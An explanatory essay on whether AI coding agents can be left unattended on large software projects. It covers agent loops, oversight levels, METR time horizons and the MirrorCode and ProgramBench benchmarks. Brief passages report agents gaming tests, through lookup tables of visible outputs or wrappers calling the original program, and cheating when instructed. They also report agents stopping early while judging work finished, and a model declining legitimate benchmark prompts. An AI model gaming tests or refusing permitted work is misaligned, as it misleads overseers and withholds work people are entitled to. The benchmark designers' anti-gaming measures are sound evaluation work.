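# Can AI coding agents be left alone with large software projects?

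## What it means to leave a coding agent alone with a project

A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works in a loop, reading and editing files, running commands and tests, and acting on the results. Earlier assistants completed a line of code or wrote a function on request, and a person then ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents now do that testing themselves. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 456,000 pull requests that five leading agents opened in six months across about 61,000 projects. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that someone reviews before it joins the main codebase.

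That reviewer is the person whose absence matters here. In an unattended run, nobody reads, corrects or approves anything until the agent stops.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. When a user types a request, the software around the model, known as the harness, puts it into a prompt along with standing instructions, a list of tools, and a description of the machine and of the folders the agent may write to. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular command. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times. The loop ends when the model writes a message with no tool call in it, and control returns to the user.

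Ben Sghaier and colleagues follow one such loop as Qwen Code, an open-source agent, works on a failing test. The model first sends a request to run the test, and the output confirms the failure. It then requests the relevant source files, reads them, requests an edit and runs the test again. If the test still fails, the agent adds the new error message to the prompt and the model tries again.

A run ends when the model judges that the job is finished, and that judgement can be wrong. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to one of the strongest current models, warns that on long tasks the model sometimes ends its turn with a list of remaining work, or stops at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. A person at the keyboard can get it going again in a few seconds, but if it stops at one in the morning with nobody there, the rest of the night is lost unless the harness restarts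 the work.

The model also keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the whole history each time. If every step adds *k* tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), then after *n* steps the harness has sent *k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. With 500 steps of 1,000 tokens, the total is about 125 million, and the last call contains half a million. Bolin acknowledges that the traffic grows quadratically. Caching reuses the computation for the unchanged start of the prompt, so the computation needed to run the model grows roughly linearly. But caching doesn't shorten the prompt, and the model limits how long a prompt can be.

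### The context window, compaction and the harness

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from September 2025, describes recall becoming gradually less accurate as the window fills, in every model but more steeply in some. Anthropic did not expect larger windows to solve the problem.

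The usual remedy is compaction, which lets a run continue after its context window would have filled up. When the conversation nears the limit, the harness has the model summarise the work so far, then opens a new window with the summary in place of the history. In 2025, the summary in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and dropped redundant command output. The agent then continued with the summary and the five files it had opened most recently. Codex compacts automatically once the token count passes a threshold.

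A summary leaves things out, and nobody knows at the time which omissions will matter. Suppose an agent discovers in its second hour that a payment module rounds half-cents down on purpose. The summary omits this, and in the ninth hour the agent mistakes the rounding for a bug and changes it. A person who had followed the work might have remembered. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites such losses as a reason to keep a complete log of the session outside the context window, where the agent can look up earlier events. The agent can then recover the lost detail, but it still needs some reason to look for it.

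The harness greatly affects results. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares leaderboard entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The success rate was 58.0% in one harness and 79.8% in another. But more elaborate harnesses are not reliably better. Ben Sghaier and colleagues held the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code on 50 bug-fixing tasks. They found no statistically significant improvement in the share of bugs fixed, though later releases used nearly twice as many tokens.

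Harness features can also become unnecessary when the model changes. Anthropic had built context resets into a harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as its context window filled. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets were useless. A claim that a model worked alone for two days therefore applies to that model in a particular harness.

### Three levels of oversight

Take a small feature request. An online shop wants a button on its order-history page that downloads a customer's orders as a spreadsheet.

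Continuous supervision means that a developer follows each change as the agent makes it. The developer might see the agent start writing a date-formatting function in the order code, remember that the invoice page already has one, and tell the agent to use that instead. The harness can enforce some of this supervision. Codex, for example, gives the model rules about when to ask permission before running a command.

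Under checkpoint review, the developer looks in at set points, and the run is unattended in between. The developer might read the agent's plan, leave it to work, and come back to a pull request with 120 changed lines in four files. Whether they notice the second date function among those changes depends on how carefully they read and how well they know the invoice page. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, an OpenAI account of one such experiment, Choi (2026) recommends this arrangement: "steering at milestones instead of micromanaging every line".

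In outcome-only checking, nobody reads the code. The shop's owner could do it without knowing how to program, by clicking the button, opening the spreadsheet and comparing a few orders with what the page shows. The numbers match, so the feature goes live, and the second date function stays in the codebase unnoticed.

The difference hardly matters for one button, but it can accumulate in a large project because later features build on code that nobody looked at. However, close supervision occupies a person for as long as the agent runs, which defeats most of the purpose of an agent that can run for days.

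### Three meanings of "long"

People who report that an agent did a long piece of work may mean any of three things.

Leaving an agent alone may mean letting it run for a long time. In Choi's February 2026 experiment, GPT-5.3-Codex started from an empty project and a written specification for a design tool. It ran for about 25 hours without interruption and produced about 30,000 lines of code. Running time is a poor measure of how much an agent got done, since an agent that makes no progress can also run for a long time. It also depends on how fast the model is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly, which can shorten a job without making it any easier.

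They may instead mean how long a person would need for the same task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, bases its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, on this. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. An agent with a time horizon of one day might need only forty minutes for a task that would take a person a day. Choi goes straight from the 25-hour run to METR's measure, and a reader could easily think they measure the same thing.

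The last meaning is how long the codebase has to stay workable. Developers may change the shop's code every week for ten years. A measurement of a single task, in agent hours or human hours, doesn't cover what happens after the task is done.

In practice, these lengths don't predict one another. An agent can do several weeks of human work in a 14-hour run and still leave code that nobody can extend. Whether that is a failure depends on the project. Internal quality hardly matters in a script that is used for one afternoon to convert an old database and then deleted, but it does matter in the shop. Choi presented the design tool as an experiment and said it was not ready for production, so its 25-hour run provides evidence about sustained work but very little about code that has to last.

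### Correctness and maintainability

A test is a small program that runs part of the software and checks the result. For the export button, a test might create a customer with two orders, call the export function and confirm that the file has two rows with the right totals. Tests do much to make unattended work possible because they let an agent find mistakes without a person pointing them out.

An agent that can see the tests can write code that passes them and does little else. Evaluators therefore score agents with held-out tests, which the agent never sees while it works. SWE-Bench, a widely used benchmark that takes its tasks from real code repositories, has two sets of held-out tests, as Gorinova and colleagues explain. One set contains tests that failed before the change and must now pass, and the other contains tests that passed before and must still pass. The second set guards against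 regressions, which are features that worked before a change and fail after it. It would be a regression if the agent altered the shop's existing date function to suit the spreadsheet and invoices then showed the day and month the wrong way round.

All of this concerns correctness, or whether the software does what it should today. Maintainability is how easily people or agents can understand the code and change it later. Technical debt is the extra work that shortcuts add to later changes. The duplicate date function is a small example. Every test passes for now, but when the shop expands abroad and needs a new date format, somebody will have to change both copies and may well find only one.

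Gorinova and colleagues of Tessl, a company that has built its own agent harness, argue that this is a general blind spot. Tests check local behaviour, so an agent can pass them all and still damage the codebase in ways that a reviewer would reject at a glance. They point to the gap between headline scores above 70% on a human-checked version of SWE-Bench and the 35% to 64% of pull requests that real projects accepted in the large count of agent work. The comparison is suggestive at best, because maintainers turn down pull requests for many reasons, including not wanting the feature, and the agents in that count were older than today's.

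Newer models can still have this problem. Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026, lists repeating existing code instead of merging it among the behaviours developers may run into with a coding agent, as in the earlier date function example.

Even if agents make all the later changes, they still have to be able to work with the code. It may then no longer matter whether a human can follow it, but an agent would still have to find both copies of the date function while searching a large codebase through a limited context window.

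### Where the tools stand

In December 2026 the leading models for this work include Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is available in Codex (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Many developers keep a cheaper model for everyday tasks. Mowshowitz, for example, uses Claude Opus 5.5 for most things and saves Fable for long or difficult ones (*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). Agents now routinely finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they are less dependable on work that is harder to specify and score. Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

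A day-long task is still a small part of a large project, and the code it produces may not be something the next task can build on. The evidence has to establish which kinds of project an agent can handle, at what level of oversight, and with what loss of quality.

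## Estimating how large a task an agent can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known basis for estimating how likely an agent is to finish a task when left alone. It converts a model's record on a few hundred tasks into a task length in hours, and the same calculation gives the chance of success on shorter and longer tasks. But the hours measure how long a particular kind of person takes to do a particular kind of task, and the figures for the strongest models have become very uncertain.

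### How METR arrives at a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out METR's method. The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each had instructions, any files needed to start, and an automatic way of scoring the result. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only example files to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, so that it runs thirty times faster.

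METR then timed people on the tasks. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, had them work in the same environment as the agents, and paid bonuses for finishing quickly. METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the human time for each task, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is five. When METR had no usable human time, its researchers estimated one.

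The agent attempts each task several times. METR currently uses six runs, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run counts as a success or a failure, and people review any run in which the agent may have gamed the tests.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, to predict its chance of success *p* from the human time *t*:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

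Here *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, whatever *b* is. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal (*h*/*t*)^*b*, so the logarithm of the odds falls linearly with the logarithm of human time. Doubling a task's length therefore cuts the odds by the same factor whether the task grows from one hour to two or from ten to twenty.

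The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, at *t* = *h*/4^(1/*b*). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The ratio is roughly four, so *b* was close to 1.

A 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks of the same length. METR, which at the time estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, looked at how the agent did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian and Drew Nguyen found a similar pattern across 26 models. For 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same result, although independent runs would have agreed only about 60% of the time. An agent that fails a task once will therefore often fail it again.

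### From one task to a whole project

Take an invented agent with *h* = 16 hours and *b* = 1. The formula gives these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

Someone who needs 99% reliability can give an agent with a 16-hour horizon (two working days) only about ten minutes of work at a time. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

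Suppose the online shop wants a system for handling returns, and a developer splits it into five tasks of four hours each: a request form, database records, refunds, emails and stock updates. If the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at each task, the tasks are independent and nobody checks the work in between, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or 33%. To raise that to 80%, the agent would have to succeed at each task 95.6% of the time, which on this curve would require its horizon to rise from 16 hours to about 88.

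The formula gives 44% for a single 20-hour task and 33% for five tasks that add up to 20 hours. METR treats these as different kinds of work. It wants each task to be one coherent piece that nobody could easily divide, so it would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The returns system is somewhere in between, because different people could write the five parts, but the refund code has to use the database records.

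Multiplying the five chances also assumes that every mistake is final, but an agent can notice a failing test and fix the cause. If the invented agent recognised each failure and got one more try with a fresh 80% chance, it would succeed at each task 96% of the time and at all five 82% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that models had become better at this kind of recovery. After reading through failed runs, they attributed 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 to repeating an action that had already failed, but only 2 of 32 by the later model o1. The real gain from retrying is smaller than in this example, though, because so many failures recur. An agent may also not retry at all, and half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early.

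Mistakes that the agent doesn't notice, by contrast, lower its chance of finishing. Suppose it sets up the database so that a refund has an amount but no currency. Every test passes, because the tests use only one currency, and the agent then builds the refunds and emails on top of those records. The early error makes the later tasks harder. If the chance of success dropped by five percentage points with each task, from 80% for the first to 60% for the fifth, all five would succeed only 16% of the time. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate how much it matters to catch a mistake before the agent builds on it.

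### The measured figures up to May 2026

In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The longest horizon they measured was under an hour.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, updated the estimates using 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The different set of tasks changed some results considerably. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, with no change to the model, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

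Claude Opus 4.6 came out a month later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours. She warned against taking the number literally, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

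| Model | METR first reported a horizon | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

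The first four rows use the January 2026 estimates. The intervals widen because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. To find where success drops to 50%, it needs many tasks on either side of that point, and its longest tasks take people only about 30 hours. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, METR noted on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

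Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes it as a fundamental problem that benchmarks able to measure models cost more to create as the models become more capable. If METR wanted four people to attempt each of 30 tasks lasting 40 hours, that would take 4,800 hours of professional work, nearly twice the 2,529 hours behind all the human attempts in the 2025 paper. MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs, takes a different approach to long tasks.

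### METR's update of November 2026

METR set out its current position on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new evaluations of public models. The evaluations still measure tasks by how long they take humans, but they add tasks with much longer estimated times than those in the original set. They also add open-ended tasks that require judgement, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research.

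On the tasks with checkable answers, the trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and *b* is still about 1, GPT-6 Astra would succeed at a four-hour task 91% of the time and at five independent four-hour tasks in a row 62% of the time. The 2025 paper had projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach it in a little over seven months.

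Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. When they designed new AI evaluations, METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task involves writing software, but a large software project includes similar decisions. A test can check whether the shop's refunds add up, but someone has to judge whether returns should be part of the order records or separate from them, and it may be a year before anyone knows whether the choice was a good one.

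The reliability of a figure like "a working week" also depends on the human times behind it. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may rest on a few attempts or an estimate, and it leaves out people who tried and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's time horizons and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because a task that defeats many professionals is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

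That factor turns a 40-hour horizon into a range of 17 to 92 hours. The chance of completing five four-hour tasks in a row would then range from 36% to 81%. The evidence that agents are improving quickly is therefore much stronger than any estimate of what a particular agent will complete on a particular project.

### Whose hours they are

METR warns against several misreadings of the measure. One is confusing it with how long an agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

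The hours represent how long a task takes a newcomer. METR's professionals had never seen the task before, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who has worked on the same code for years would usually be much faster. Kwa and colleagues measured this difference on a small set of changes to METR's own software, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' success rates on these changes were consistent with the contractors' times and lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

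This affects anyone who plans work by how many hours their own team would need. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, 40 hours of a newcomer's work would take a maintainer between about two and eight hours. The ratio probably shrinks on long tasks, because a newcomer who spends a week in a codebase gets to know it. Still, a job that a team's lead developer expects to finish in a week could be far beyond an agent with a one-week horizon.

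METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Each is self-contained, has clear instructions, and has a result that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a limited resource that the agent can use up, or a need to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. At that rate, a task with a score of 8 would have a success rate almost 40 points below that of an average one. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

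Some of the work in a large project can be made as self-contained and checkable as METR's tasks. For the shop's export button, that requires a list of columns, a file format and a few example orders. It is harder to do for a request like "make the checkout less confusing", however short the eventual change is.

### Whether the hours carry over to real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is far larger than people who rely on METR's chart assume. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published on how well AI does on work inside the two companies. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, estimates on METR's scale were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models of 1 September 2026, the METR-scale estimate was 26.7 hours, which was 133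 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That implies task lengths on real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

One weakness of the comparison is that Naam's hours on METR's scale are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, rather than measured by METR. They also go beyond the range in which METR considered its tasks reliable. Fithian's work gives a reason to be careful with such extrapolation. Between 2 and 30 minutes, the time a task takes a human is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Tasks of several days may not follow the straight line either.

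Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the argument. People inside a company sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or describe them so poorly that nobody could do them. If more than a fifth of requests are like that, no agent can reach 80% success at any task length. METR's suite excludes such tasks as far as possible, and in 2025 its researchers confirmed that a person had completed each task in the suite at least once. But the objection is of limited comfort to someone with a real project, where requests are also sometimes unclear or impossible.

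METR had already responded to this kind of criticism on its results page. It acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, a range that includes Naam's ratios. But METR defends the trend. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, at different absolute levels, and Kwa and colleagues found that agents had improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones. On tasks of under an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points between early 2023 and the first half of 2025.

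So the disagreement is over whether the gap stays the same size. If it does, horizons on real work double as quickly as those on METR's tasks, and a 12-minute horizon would reach four hours in about 16 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Neither this nor METR's evidence on messy tasks settles the question, because OpenAI's result covers a short period at one company and METR's evidence comes from models that are now old.

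A team can decide what to delegate without waiting for an answer. Before giving the agent each request, the shop's developers could write down how long they think the work would take them, and later note whether they could use the result. After about fifty requests, including the unclear ones, they would have a rough estimate of how the agent's success rate on their own code varies with the time a task would take them.

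## Specifying a whole program and letting the agent build it

An agent that works alone for days runs into hundreds of questions that its instructions don't answer, such as whether the program should print nothing or an error when the input file is empty, or which of two customers with the same name comes first in a list. A developer at the keyboard could answer these in seconds, but an unattended agent has to guess unless it has some way of finding out.

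An agent copying an existing program can use the original as a reference program, whose output determines whether the agent's version behaves correctly. Suppose the online shop has an old command-line tool that turns each day's orders into a stock report, and the owner wants the same tool in a newer programming language. If the agent isn't sure how to count a cancelled order, it can give one to the old tool and look at the report. Once the agent has finished, a script can run both versions on the same orders and compare the reports, so nobody has to read the code to find out whether it works.

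This is probably the most favourable case for leaving an agent alone with a large project. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how far agents get when they have a reference program, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

### How MirrorCode works

The research group Epoch AI developed *MirrorCode* with METR and announced it on 26 June in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). It consists of 25 programs for agents to rebuild. All of them run from the command line, where a user types a command and the program prints text in reply. They include Unix utilities, interpreters for programming languages, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression.

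The agent gets the program's documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program on any input. It can't read the source code, go online or use third-party libraries, so it has to design the whole program itself and can't translate existing code piece by piece.

Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, which Epoch AI drew from the program's own test suite, real-world data and inputs that language models helped to write. Each test runs a command and checks that the output, including any error messages, exactly matches the original program's. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests from the agent, which can run the others on its code at any time. If a program had 1,000 tests and 340 were hidden, an agent that only wrote a lookup table of the visible outputs would pass the 660 visible tests and fail nearly all the hidden ones.

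Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if every test passes, so a program can work well for almost every purpose and still count as a failure. If an agent's version had a 99.9% chance of passing each of 2,000 independent tests, it would pass them all only about 14% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰⁰). Perfect scores are more likely than that in practice, because real tests aren't independent and one bug tends to break several of them.

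The design also rules out some ways of gaming the tests. An agent might write a thin wrapper that passes every command to the original program and prints its output. Epoch AI therefore scores the agent's code in a separate environment without the original program, so the wrapper has nothing to call. In one check, Epoch AI told agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current harness.

### The gotree run

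Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees. It has about 16,000 lines of Go code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7, the leading model when MirrorCode came out, rebuilt it in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours of work, so the agent was about 6 to 49 times as fast.

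The human figure is an estimate with a wide range, but even its low end is more than twice as long as METR's longest tasks. If it is roughly right, an agent did a job in the first half of 2026 that was too long for METR's suite to measure.

The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, and Epoch AI, in its main text, both describe the task as solved, although Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that it isn't solved under the benchmark's own rule. The one failure involved a rarely used command that changes date annotations. It wouldn't affect a biologist who never uses that command, but it would leave one who runs it every day with a broken tool. The 99.95% score doesn't show which command is wrong.

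Passing the tests also didn't make the code tidy. MirrorCode's review of the agents' code found duplicated parsing and overloaded data fields. Parsing turns input text into data the program can use, and duplicate parsers cause the same trouble as the shop's two date functions. An overloaded field holds different kinds of information at different times. In the shop, a "note" field might contain a customer's comment on some orders and a refund code on others. A developer or agent who knows about only one of these uses could easily break the other.

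### Longer runs and the leaderboard

On one of MirrorCode's largest tasks, an agent worked for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. Epoch AI cites the run to show how large its budgets are compared with the $1 to $10 per task that many benchmarks spend, but doesn't say there whether the agent succeeded. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model failed the most complex tasks at launch, so success would have been unusual. The run is good evidence that an agent can keep working for 19 days, but not that the last two weeks were worth the cost.

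That run would have ended after a week under the rules of Epoch AI's public leaderboard, which limit each attempt to 7 days and 10 billion tokens. The leaderboard uses the 15 programs in the benchmark's medium and large groups, and the agent has to write each one in two languages, usually Go and Ada. Models have been trained on much less Ada than Go. Each model attempts each of the 30 tasks three times, and its score is the average rate of perfect results across the 15 programs.

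Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, and Claude Fable 5 had reached about 64% by August 2026. Each program is worth 6.7 percentage points, so the difference is little more than one program. The two figures also may not be strictly comparable, because the evaluations in the MirrorCode paper covered all 25 programs, used more languages than the leaderboard, and gave most programs a smaller token budget.

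Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 167 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 164 on Epoch AI's index of software engineering benchmarks. These scores suggest the two companies are close on this kind of work, but they don't show how many programs each model could rebuild.

The leaderboard averages over attempts, so a score of 64% may include programs that the agent rebuilds every time and others that it manages once in six tries. If a team has a reference program, this unreliability mainly costs money, because the team can start three runs, compare each result with the original and keep the best one. Otherwise, somebody has to work out which of the three to trust.

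### Why ProgramBench scores are so much lower

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) sets agents almost the same problem with 200 open-source programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, the PHP interpreter and the video converter FFmpeg. The agent gets the documentation and a compiled program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access and may write in any language. Yang and colleagues tested nine models in May 2026, and none fully rebuilt any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

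Newer models soon did better. On 12 May, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task, writing it in C at one reasoning setting and in Python at another. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 had fully rebuilt 37 of the 200 programs (18.5%).

Results for Claude Fable 5 are harder to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent evaluations Fable 5 declined some of the prompts, while others went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that this fallback rate was 100% on ProgramBench. A low score listed for Fable 5 would therefore be weak evidence about its ability. The task instructions in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) open by calling ProgramBench a reverse-engineering benchmark, and that wording may have been enough to trigger safeguards against misuse.

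Opus 4.7 allows the clearest comparison, because its results on both benchmarks date from the first half of 2026.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can see | about two thirds | none |
| Limits per attempt | 7 days and 10 billion tokens (leaderboard) | 6 hours and 1,000 steps |
| Spending by Claude Opus 4.7 | $251 on gotree | $3.81 per program on average |
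| Perfect results, Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |
| Later score | about 64% (Claude Fable 5, August 2026) | 18.5% (Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026) |

Program size can't explain much of this gap. The median program in ProgramBench has 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree, and the nine models also failed on the small programs, the smallest of which has 212 lines.

Opus 4.7 spent far less on each program, but the limits didn't force it to. Agents handed in their work voluntarily in 98.1% of all runs. Opus 4.7 stopped after an average of 93 calls to the model, and GPT 5.4 after 16. They presumably judged their programs finished, and they had no failing tests to show otherwise. On MirrorCode, an agent that fails 40 of 1,300 visible tests can see that its program is unfinished and which 40 tests to investigate. The visible tests are probably a large part of why agents on MirrorCode worked long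 enough to use a bigger budget.

*ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, provides some evidence for this. The team ran ProgramBench with a harness that makes the agent go back and check its work. In one session, an analyst explores the original program and writes down how it behaves. In a second, an implementer writes the code from those notes, without access to the original. The analyst then compares the two programs and lists the differences for the implementer to fix, for up to five rounds. With this harness, Qwen3.8-27B, a small model, passed 55.7% of the tests, up from 34.9%. A version of the model with extra training passed 43.5% with one round, 54.1% with three and 56.3% with five.

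But the share of programs that Qwen3.8-27B rebuilt perfectly stayed at 0.5%, one program out of 200. The same harness raised the share of tests passed by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by only 1.3 percentage points. Repeated checking recovered a lot of ordinary behaviour that a weak model had missed, but very little of the last few percent needed for an exact copy.

Some of ProgramBench's tasks may also be unreasonably hard. The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, while the agent doing the task has only user documentation, which rarely describes every output. Yang, Lieret and colleagues reply that the agent can run the original program on any input, so it can find the correct output for any test by running the same command. They audited all 200 tasks and found no tests that used options missing from the documentation. This answers the objection that the tasks are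 impossible, but an agent will only discover what a program does with a negative page number if it thinks of trying one, and it has no example tests to suggest this. MirrorCode gives the agent example inputs, which narrow down what it has to explore.

The scoring rules are similar, since both benchmarks require every test to pass. Running ProgramBench with two thirds of its tests visible would show how much of the gap comes from feedback and how much from harder or less carefully chosen programs.

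Even a perfect score on ProgramBench would leave a lot unchecked. Across a sample of 100 programs, the tests run 79.7% of the original's lines on average, but only 46.7% of FFmpeg's, so a version of FFmpeg with large pieces missing could pass. The score also leaves out speed, memory use and how the code is organized. The agents organized their code very differently from people. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines in 3 files, while the median original had 3,068 lines in 15 files. The agents also wrote far fewer functions and made them longer. Some of the difference in length may be due to missing features, though short code is often good.

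### Whether the models remembered the source code

Both benchmarks use open-source programs, so the original code was probably in the models' training data. An agent that appears to work out gotree's behaviour by experiment might partly be reproducing what it learned from that code. If so, the result would be a poor guide to what the agent could do with a company's private software.

Cutting off the internet is necessary, but it only prevents agents from looking the code up. When Yang, Lieret and colleagues gave four models internet access but still forbade them to find the source code, a panel of AI judges flagged between 20% and 36% of tasks for three of the models, mostly because the agent had looked it up. Memory is harder to block. ProgramBench's instructions tell the agent to work from observation alone even if it recognises the program, but a model can't ignore what it learned in training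 just because it is told to.

Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but didn't dominate them, and it expects the agents' abilities to carry over to code that models have never seen.

The successes support this argument better than the failures do. If agents can rebuild programs they haven't memorised, memorisation can't be necessary. But a program that appears often in training data may also be large and complicated, so an agent could remember parts of it and still fail. A model may also have learned how a program handles an odd case without being able to recite the code, and a screen for recited code would miss that.

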